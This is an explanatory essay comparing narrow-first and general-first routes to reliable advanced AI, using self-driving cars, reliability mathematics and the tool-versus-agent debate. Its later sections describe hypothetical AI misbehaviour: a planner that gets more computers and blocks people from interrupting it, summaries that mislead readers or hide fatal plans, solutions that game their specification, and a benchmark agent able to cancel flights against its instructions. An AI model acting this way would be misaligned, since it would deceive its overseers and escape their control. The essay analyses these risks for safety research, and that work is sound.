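# Reliable but narrow or general but unreliable: two paths to safe advanced AI

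## The two paths and the terms for comparing them

Developers who want AI that is both broadly capable and reliable can work on the two qualities in either order. On the narrow-first path, they make a system highly reliable at a small range of tasks, then widen the range while keeping the reliability. On the general-first path, they build a system that can attempt a very wide range of tasks, accept frequent failures at first, then reduce them. The order matters for AI safety because the failures of a very capable system could do serious harm, and people are exposed to any failures that happen before the system becomes reliable.

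Self-driving cars illustrate the two paths. Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet owns, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, but only inside set service areas. In November 2026 it enlarged its San Diego area by 80%, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026). Tesla, by contrast, says in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that its cars can drive "almost anywhere", but that none of the features replace the driver. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the company's fine print requires even the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road.

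### Scope and reliability as two axes

Both cars can be plotted on a graph of reliability against scope. Scope, on the horizontal axis, is the range of tasks and situations that a system can handle or that its operator allows it to handle. Reliability, on the vertical axis, is how consistently the system does what its users require within a stated scope, given as a failure rate per task, hour or mile. Waymo's car is high on the left. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, puts Waymo's crashes per mile 68% below those of human drivers in the same cities. Tesla's car is much further right but lower, at least while it needs a human to catch its mistakes.

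The narrow-first path gains reliability and then generality, going up the left side of the plane and then across, while the general-first path gains them in the opposite order, going along the bottom and then up. Both lead to the same corner, where a system does many things and rarely fails at any of them.

Widening a system's scope without making it less reliable is harder than it sounds, because a failure rate is an average over the whole scope. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a car fails badly once in a million miles in its home district, and its owner starts using it in a new district where it fails badly once in 10,000 miles. If a tenth of all its driving is now in the new district, the overall rate rises to one bad failure in about 92,000 miles, roughly eleven times what it was, even though the car is no worse in its home district. A failure rate therefore means little without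 a stated scope.

A forerunner of the plane is "Levels of AGI", a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the framework's two measures, performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks at which it reaches a target level. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) builds on the table these measures form. The table places IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in the same box, for narrow systems that do at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

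Performance in that sense differs from reliability. A coding model might beat nearly every human programmer in a contest and still delete the wrong folder once in every few hundred jobs, and the deletion is what matters for safety. The policy report *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) comes closer to the sense needed here. It divides reliability into accuracy and consistency, where consistency means that the same input yields the same output each time. A failure rate measures inaccuracy directly but measures inconsistency only when the variation produces a wrong result, so two correct answers in different words do not count against a system.

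The horizontal axis also needs more than two values. Morris and colleagues called systems either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that this treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, recounts their objection. They propose five grades of generality above a null grade: mastery of a single task, such as one game; a family of related tasks; several domains that call on different abilities; most human cognitive domains; and all human cognitive domains. They put Waymo's car in the second of these five grades. It would stay there if the company doubled its territory, since the task would still be driving. Scope is the finer measure, because it widens when the car can drive in a new neighbourhood or in snow.

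### The driving levels

Car engineers already have terms for who does the driving and under what conditions. The standard reference, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road and supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car does all the driving within its operating domain, the written conditions, such as place, speed and weather, under which it may work, but a human must be ready to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, driverless operation, no human needs to be ready to take over. If something breaks or the car is about to leave its operating domain, it brings itself to a safe stop. At Level 5, the domain is unrestricted, and the car can go wherever a typically skilled driver could.

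TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* notes that Tesla's system is Level 2. It remains Level 2 no matter how rarely drivers touch the wheel. Waymo's system is Level 4. No Level 5 car exists yet, according to IIHS.

Manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the feature to do, and no test measures it, so the level does not show how reliable the feature is. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a safety driver aboard, and a Level 5 car does not drop a level when it meets a road it cannot manage. SAE International states that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 or 3.

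How hard a level is to reach also depends on the domain. The driverless shuttles that have carried airport passengers along enclosed tracks for decades count as Level 4, but a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. "Level 4" alone could describe a system that works only in a parking garage or one that works across a whole city. SAE International treats the human's role and the operating domain as separate axes, which it combined into one scale for simplicity, and it asks anyone describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 to state both.

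### Three senses of "narrow"

Carchidi remarks that large language models have made the old division between narrow and general models look quaint. That seems right about what the leading models can do. But people also use "narrow" to describe a system's training and its permissions, and a system can be narrow in one sense and broad in another.

Narrow training means that developers trained the system on material about one kind of task. AlphaGo, for example, learned from professional Go games and from playing against itself. Narrow ability means that the system can do only a few things, which usually follows from narrow training. AlphaGo cannot play draughts or write a letter. Narrow permission means that an operator or a regulator lets the system do only a few things, even if it can do more.

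In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission cleared Waymo to serve the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reported that Waymo said it would expand gradually, so the law allowed far more than the company offered. A company may also restrict its cars to fewer places than they can handle. SAE International notes that manufacturers may limit an operating domain for reasons of revenue or risk management unrelated to the technology. A car that could manage every road in the United States would still count as Level 5 if the law were the only thing keeping it from crossing into Canada.

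AlphaGo needs no rule against issuing refunds because it is unable to issue them. A general model that an airline uses for bookings is able to do many things the airline would not want, so the limits on what it is permitted to do have to hold, and some are weak. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) cites an airline agent in a benchmark that can cancel a flight the customer has already flown. The model's written instructions prohibited this, but no code enforced the rule.

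### Narrowness and agency

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Narrow systems can be agents. A chess engine, for example, only plays chess, but it chooses a series of moves to win. A question-answering model can discuss chess, tax law and plumbing without pursuing a goal of its own, so a system can be general without being an agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate the two properties by grading systems on four scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy, which they adapted from the driving levels, is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much the system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so acting on a simulated game board counts for less than acting on a street. Goal complexity is how intricate an aim the system can pursue, and generality is graded on the ladder described above.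 They profiled four systems, including two language models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than AlphaGo or the Waymo car and less autonomous than either. The goal column is harder to interpret. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a higher grade there than AlphaGo because it can respond sensibly to a range of complicated requests, whereas AlphaGo aims only to maximise its chance of winning. The grade does not show whether ChatGPT-3.5 has aims of its own. It takes a task from each question and stops once it has answered.

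Agency also depends on a model's tools and surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that these can give the same underlying model very different profiles. For example, a question-answering model can become an agent without new training if people give it a browser, a memory and permission to run commands.

### Four test cases

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is narrow in training and ability, but not in permission, since researchers may apply it to almost any protein. It returns a predicted structure and a scientist decides what to do with it, so it is not an agent.

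A robotaxi has a somewhat wider ability, since driving combines many tasks, but a much tighter permission, limited to particular streets. It also shows that a narrow system can be an agent. It plans a route, gives way, changes lanes and trades speed against safety with no human at the controls, though it may ask a remote worker for help in unusual situations.

A general model locked inside a customer-service interface is hard to classify. Its developers trained it on text of every sort, so its abilities are wide, but the airline or bank that deploys it permits only a short list of actions. Hong and colleagues class such a system as domain-specific because it has a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools for those tasks, with no access to the internet and no way to run arbitrary code. That describes the product well, but not the model inside it. The product therefore belongs well to the left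 of the model on the plane, and any claim about reliability has to specify which of the two it concerns. The product may not be an agent if it only answers questions, but it is one if it can issue refunds and rebook passengers.

Hong and colleagues count Anthropic's Claude Code as a general-purpose agent, even though coding is one profession, because it can edit files, run commands and reach the internet. Those tools are enough to do most of what a computer can do. Claude Code is therefore an agent that is broad in training, ability and permission. A cautious user can still narrow its permission, for instance by confining it to one folder.

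### The safety question and the main camps

People disagree about whether building reliability or generality first leads to fewer serious failures on the way to very capable AI. The comparison has to count failures along the whole route, including those of early versions in public use. People also disagree about whether any developer can keep to the safer path, since one that tries may run out of money or lose to rivals who took the other path.

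Hardly any project follows either path in pure form. Tesla's general-first system also has a narrow, driverless branch: in August 2026 the company's robotaxis in Austin appeared to be running without supervision, as Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported. Waymo, which started small, had reached 14 cities by September, by the count of Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The main camps are these:

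- Advocates of tool AI want systems that inform people or perform set tasks for them, and that pursue no goals of their own in the world.
- Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, sees a route to general ability through many AI services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources and time.
- Waymo makes its cars driverless in a small area and then enlarges the area; Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that it calls growing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit".
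- Tesla offers driver assistance nearly everywhere and means to remove the human later.
- Supporters of iterative deployment release general models in stages and correct the faults that turn up in use.
- Hong and colleagues would give agents bounded jobs and have ordinary code block forbidden actions.
- Carchidi holds that today's general models cannot meet the standard for safety-critical work, and wants public money for hybrids that join machine learning to older, rule-based AI.

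## How reliability is measured and why narrowing the domain helps

How much a developer gains by keeping a system's scope small depends on how failures add up across situations and across the steps of a task, and on how much testing it takes to show that failures are rare.

### Failure as a weighted sum

To calculate a system's average failure rate, multiply each situation's share of total use, w, by the failure rate within it, f, and add up the results:

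failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in a city where it sometimes snows, and its record looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Situation | Share of miles | Bad failures per million miles | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 90% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Heavy rain at night | 9% | 5 | 0.45 |
| Snow | 1% | 200 | 2.00 |
| All driving | 100% | | 3.35 |

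Snow accounts for 1% of the miles and 60% of the failures. If the company parks its cars whenever it snows, the other two rows contribute 1.35 failures over the remaining 99% of the miles, or 1.36 per million miles. The failure rate falls by 59% even though the cars drive no better than before.

In return, the company gives up three or four days of service a year, probably days when people badly want a taxi. Some of those people will drive themselves through the snow instead, and any crashes they have will not appear in the company's figures. Parking the cars on rainy nights too would lower the rate only from 1.36 to 1.00, and the company would give up nine times as many miles as it does for snow. An exclusion lowers the rate only if the system does worse than its own average in the excluded situation, so the first few exclusions tend to lower the rate most for each mile given up.

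The rule also has to hold in practice. If storms start mid-trip and the cars still drive a tenth of the old snow miles, the rate is 1.56 rather than 1.36.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) defines an operating domain as a probability distribution over scenarios rather than a list of them, so the definition includes how often each one occurs. A city's streets are the same in summer and winter, but the frequency of rain, darkness and glare changes, so the same car can have a different failure rate in each season.

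Rare situations still matter for a large fleet. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke as saying that every week or month, the fleet encounters something a human driver might encounter once in a lifetime.

The formula applies to language models too, with users' requests as the situations. An airline that restricts a general model to booking questions brings the share of medical or legal questions close to zero. Unlike snow on the road, though, requests can come from people who are trying to break the model and look for the ones it handles worst. The shares the airline saw in testing may therefore not hold once the public can use the product.

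### Compounding over many steps

Many tasks fail if any one of their steps fails. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a system that gets 99% of steps right:

- 10 steps: 0.99¹⁰ = 90%
- 100 steps: 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%
- 500 steps: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.7%

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task a system can finish at a chosen success rate s, which is ln s / ln p steps. At 99% per step, a system has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the system do tasks ten times as long.

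Real systems can be more or less reliable than the formula pⁿ predicts. They are less reliable when their own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then fed them one word at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best model in this test fell below 50% within 15 turns. Their accuracy per step fell as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes of their own. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not.

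Multiplying per-step success rates underestimates the chance of finishing a task when something catches the errors. Suppose a checker detects nine out of ten wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and has the system redo whatever it rejects. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 500 steps rises from 0.7% to about 60%. Software developers get some of this benefit from automatic tests, but an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account may not be able to redo it.

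*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took error-catching much further. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small, cheap language model produced a single move, based on the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system sampled answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other. It also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning. It finished the puzzle without a mistake.

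Voting reduces errors by multiplying small probabilities. Suppose a right answer with probability p competes with a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes. The wrong answer then wins with a probability of about ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, that is roughly one in a million, so a 500-step task would succeed 99.95% of the time. Each step requires at least three answers.

The calculation assumes that the model's errors rarely coincide. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it got none of them wrong both times, but one step of the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting. If a model had a consistent misconception, voting would select the wrong answer. The puzzle suited the method unusually well because it splits into tiny steps, each with one correct answer. This meant that each call gave a general model a very narrow task.

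Splitting a task so finely also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026) points out that a step performed in complete isolation has no memory of earlier steps, so if an error gets through, later steps cannot notice and undo it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work for long periods, treats the idea that errors compound independently as a useful starting assumption rather than a confirmed law. It finds that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

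### Success rates and task length

Most real tasks aren't divided into countable steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, usually reports the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate. Few people would hand over important work to an agent that fails half the time, so the horizons at 99% and above matter more for safety.

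Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to get from one to the other. He supposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. Its success rate then halves with each additional 50% horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. If T(50%) is that horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T(50%). Setting this equal to a required rate q and taking logarithms gives:

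T(q) = T(50%) × ln q / ln 0.5

The multiplier on the 50% horizon is 0.32 for 80% reliability, 0.15 for 90% and 1/69 for 99%. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could do tasks of 3.2 hours at 80% reliability, but only about nine minutes at 99%. Under this model, an agent that can do a day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days.

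The formula implies that limiting task length is another way to narrow an agent's scope. A company can make the same agent more reliable by giving it only short tasks, much as the taxi company made its cars more reliable by parking them when it snowed.

Ord compared the model with METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. It fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For the best agent of the time, the 80% horizon was 0.25 of the 50% horizon, and the model's prediction of 0.32 was within the margin of error. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or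 that the curve might reflect a mix of people of different ability.

In February 2026 he gave up the constant hazard as a description of AI agents. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall during a task according to a shape number k. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and a k below 1 means a falling one. Every agent came out below 1. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, put most of them near 0.6 and humans at about 0.37. The horizon formula then needs its multiplier raised to the power 1/k, which makes a large difference at high success rates. For the agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon:

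| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant hazard | Horizon with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | under 1 second |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody really knows the 99% horizons. The tests contain too few failures on very short tasks to determine them.

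Researchers now disagree about whether the hazard falls at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't settle the question. Suppose an agent's hazard per minute is constant within each task but higher on some tasks than on others. The agent will fail nearly all the long high-hazard tasks, so its successes on long tasks will mostly be on low-hazard ones. The hazard will then seem to fall with task length, even though it never changes within a task.

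Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. With a constant hazard, an agent should succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single run of a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of exposure. The single task with the same success rate as the two runs will be longer than two hours if the hazard falls during a task, and shorter if it rises. For five leading models in an older METR data release, the matching single tasks were less than twice as long as the repeated ones, which counts against a constant or falling hazard. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human times. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the time people need may be a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Ord's original formula is best treated as a baseline for roughly how much shorter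 tasks must be for high reliability, and the Weibull fit implies that they must be shorter still.

### Evidence from zero failures

The formulas so far assume that failure rates are known, but in practice developers have to estimate them. Good systems fail so rarely that a test may produce no failures. Such a test still sets an upper limit on the true failure rate.

Suppose a car has a chance r of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving m miles without one is (1 − r)ᵐ, which is very close to e^(−rm) when r is small. A crash-free record of m miles is good evidence against any r that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives rm = −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, an agent that completes 300 test tasks without a failure has shown only that it probably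 fails less than 1% of the time.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its makers would need about 275 million miles without a death (2.996 / 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

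That figure is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if its true death rate were 20% below theirs, the makers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it at 95% confidence. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion. Less serious events are much easier to study because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash is enough for the crash rate. These mileages still apply, but Waymo's fleet has since grown far beyond 100 cars, so it could cover them in fewer years than the report estimated.

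Keeping a car in a small area does not reduce the number of miles needed to establish a given rate, and it can increase the number needed to show that the car matches human drivers. Kalra and Paddock used the average for all American driving and noted that a car with a restricted domain needs a different human benchmark. Suppose (again with an invented number) that people on slow city streets die at a rate of 0.5 per 100 million miles. A robotaxi confined to those streets would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers there, because driving on those streets is safer than average.

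*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how to combine road miles with evidence from a car's design and verification. It finds that the same number of miles can support a considerably stronger safety claim if the design already gives strong grounds to expect safety. This favours systems whose makers can explain in advance why they should work, which is usually easier in a narrow domain.

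### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress is a "march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one nine. Karpathy had an almost perfect ride in a Waymo prototype around 2014 and thought the technology was close. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

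The weighted sum suggests why improving reliability doesn't get easier. Each additional nine requires removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Going from 90% to 99% means preventing nine failures in every 100 tasks, and a few common causes may account for most of them. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% means preventing nine in every 10,000. By then the common causes are gone, each of the many rare ones contributes very little, and engineers may wait a long time to see one of them. Each nine also takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate. By the rule of three, a claim of 99% reliability requires 300 trials without a failure, 99.9% requires 3,000, and 99.99% requires 30,000.

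Karpathy's claim that each nine takes equal work is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but Ord's 2025 model gives a similar pattern for AI agents. If horizons double every seven months, as METR found at the time, agents take about two years to gain each further nine on tasks of a fixed length.

The choice between the two paths depends heavily on whether a developer has to work through the nines of reliability again in each new domain. Patel put the optimistic case to Karpathy that much of the decade spent on self-driving went to basic perception and common sense, which large models now supply, so taking AI into a new profession might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy was not convinced and replied that language models still have many gaps.

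Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss the same disagreement in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra, who expects faster progress, raises the possibility that training on code, games and simulations will carry over to messier work. Narayanan expects that systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences and data arrive slowly. He accepts that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against his view. If training carries over as Cotra suggests, general-first developers can easily gain many of their nines of reliability before the public is exposed to the failures. If Narayanan is right, they will have to gain them one domain at a time, as narrow-first developers do.

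### Carrying evidence into a wider domain

Even if a system's skill carries over to a new domain, its record may not prove that it is reliable there. A clean record limits the average failure rate across the mix of situations in which it was collected, but sets a much looser limit for any one of them. Suppose a car has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only 0.1% of them, or 275,000 miles, were in snow. By the rule of three, its death rate in snow could be as high as 1.09 per 100,000 miles, a thousand times the human average. The record would therefore not show how safe the car would be in a city with long winters. A company that stays in a small domain avoids this problem, since all its miles count towards the few situations it serves.

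The rule of three also assumes that every mile is an independent trial drawn from the same mix of driving conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that real driving data can cluster by route and weather and can shift over time. A million miles on one sunny commuter route are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies. New software creates the same problem, because the earlier miles were driven by the old version.

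Safety assessors often either count all the old evidence or throw it all away. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues looked for a justifiable way to give it partial weight. In their example, a car has driven through winter scenarios in a city without failing, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The researchers calculated the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that was consistent with those beliefs. By this measure, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure were worth about 120 such summer scenarios. Further winter driving added less and less confidence, and the total could never exceed a fixed limit.

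This case was favourable because the car and the streets stayed the same and the season was easier. But companies that widen a domain usually move into harder weather or onto unfamiliar roads, where an assessor has no reason to believe that the new conditions are as safe as the old ones.

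## Tool AI: systems that advise or do one job

Keeping a car to certain streets, or an agent to short tasks, limits the situations a system has to handle. Advocates of tool AI propose limiting what a system may do in the world instead. In the purest version, software may answer questions on any subject, but people decide what to do with the answers and then do it themselves. Such software could have a very wide scope, so the case for tool AI overlaps only partly with the case for the narrow-first path. Some authors also count any system that acts on its own but does only one job as a tool, and for them the overlap is larger.

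### Karnofsky's argument

The idea became a subject of debate when Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected someone to eventually build an AI far more intelligent than people that would reshape the world to suit its goals. The institute therefore wanted to work out beforehand how to give an AI goals acceptable to people, a project it called Friendly AI. Karnofsky thought this plan very dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world checked the finished design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

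His model for something safer was Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that a far more intelligent program could work in the same way, and that it would differ from an agent in a single step. Both would start by finding the action a* with the highest expected value of some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D:

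a* = the action a that maximises E[P | a, D]

An agent then carries out a*. A tool displays a*, together with its likely effects and other actions that score well.

His argument has five premises:

1. Nearly all existing software can run as a tool, so people should expect advanced AI to work that way by default.
2. Intelligence seems to involve listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any of them out. Programmers can therefore keep the calculation and leave out the execution. (Karnofsky was not highly confident of this one.)
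3. A program that only displays results has no aim that misleading the user would serve. It may misunderstand a question and rank a bad answer first, but there is no reason to expect trickery.
4. A general AI run as a tool would still be extraordinarily useful, including for working out how to build a safe agent.
5. People can examine its answers and correct the program before anyone acts on them, so they learn from experiments rather than staking everything on a theory.

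Karnofsky also answered the objection that an AI improving its own code would inevitably become an agent. He replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool. Another objection was that a tool would have to gather data itself. He replied that it could explain what data it needed and let people decide. People could then stop reviewing particular steps, one domain at a time, once experience showed that those steps worked. This part of his proposal resembles the narrow-first path, except that the system's permission to act widens over time, while its range of subjects may be wide from the start.

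His least complete answer was to the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He said that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be a good reply to the institute, but in making it he conceded that tools alone are not enough.

### How a planning tool could go wrong

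In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, the institute's co-founder Yudkowsky (2012) argued that building a safe tool would take much the same work as building a safe agent, though he did not claim that an agent would be safer. His reason was that Karnofsky's sketch left four difficult components unexplained: how the program understands what the user wants, predicts the consequences of actions, finds good plans, and explains them.

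Finding plans is hard because nobody can check every possibility. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where a computer can calculate the exact result of any move. Even so, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. For an open-ended problem, a program has to take shortcuts, so the plan it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's request.

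Explaining plans may be harder still. If someone asked Deep Blue why a move was good, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky also imagined a program that recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, but people cannot check how the protein will fold. That example is less troubling now that AlphaFold predicts protein shapes and laboratories can test the predictions one at a time. The problem remains for plans that people can only test by carrying them out, such as reorganising a country's economy.

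Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more careful procedure, in which the program would work out a policy and print it by a fixed method that served no goal. People would question the program about the policy's effects, adjust it until the policy looked safe, and then carry the policy out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that any plan has countless effects, so the program would have to know which ones people care about. A plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music, and the program's report might leave that out. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* gave a more extreme example, in which a program that picks whichever summary people would later agree was good could choose a plan to kill everyone, summarized as "cure all humans".

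Much of this disagreement depends on what the program scores. If it scores each plan by the results of carrying it out, a persuasive description doesn't raise the plan's score, and Karnofsky's third premise looks reasonable. If it instead scores the words on the screen by what happens after people read them, misleading words can score highest. One commenter on Yudkowsky's reply imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The program gives this answer because its scoring rule includes the reader's reaction, even though no one gave it a wish to deceive.

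Yudkowsky also disputed the first premise. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the software that requires their input and overlook the rest. This seems right, and it weakens the idea that advanced AI will stay in an advisory role by default. But the systems he listed do small, fixed jobs, so they do not show that a general planner is safe when it acts without approval.

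### Bostrom on searching for plans

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared four kinds of AI system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate, and a tool is software not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom's oracle can have a goal, such as giving accurate answers, whereas Karnofsky wanted a program with none.

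Bostrom saw advantages in oracles because they are relatively simple to confine and people can easily check some of their answers, including answers to hard problems. He also warned that even an oracle that worked perfectly would give great power to whoever controlled it.

Ordinary software is safe partly because programmers understand how it does its job. The programmers of a tool that could replace a general agent would only specify what counts as success and let the software search for a way to achieve it. Bostrom thought this could go wrong in two places.

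One danger is that the search finds a solution that meets the specification in a way nobody intended. In one of Bostrom's examples, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The winning circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The researchers at first thought the circuit should not work. A much more capable search could produce a medical or military plan that works in an equally unexpected way, and people might carry it out before they understood it.

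The other danger arises while the search is running. A sophisticated program may plan its own search, deciding where to look and how to use its computers. It could find that the surest way to solve the problem is to acquire more computers and stop people from interrupting it. But the plan has no effect unless something executes it. A program with a cloud account and a payment card might be able to rent a data centre, while one on an isolated machine with a fixed budget could not. Bostrom's point therefore applies more strongly to tools whose makers simply left out goals than to tools that engineers have physically isolated. He concluded that if agent-like behaviour might emerge by accident, it could be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see the criteria it acts on.

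Armstrong described a more mundane route from tool to agent in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best plan that uses the company's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anyone on the staff, so the best plan could be to put the AI in charge. The plan need not involve deception, and a manager who reads it carefully may still want to accept it.

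### Are agents worth more?

Commercial pressure is central to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay, since revised, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern argues that users will prefer agents because they are worth more and, separately, that agents will be more intelligent.

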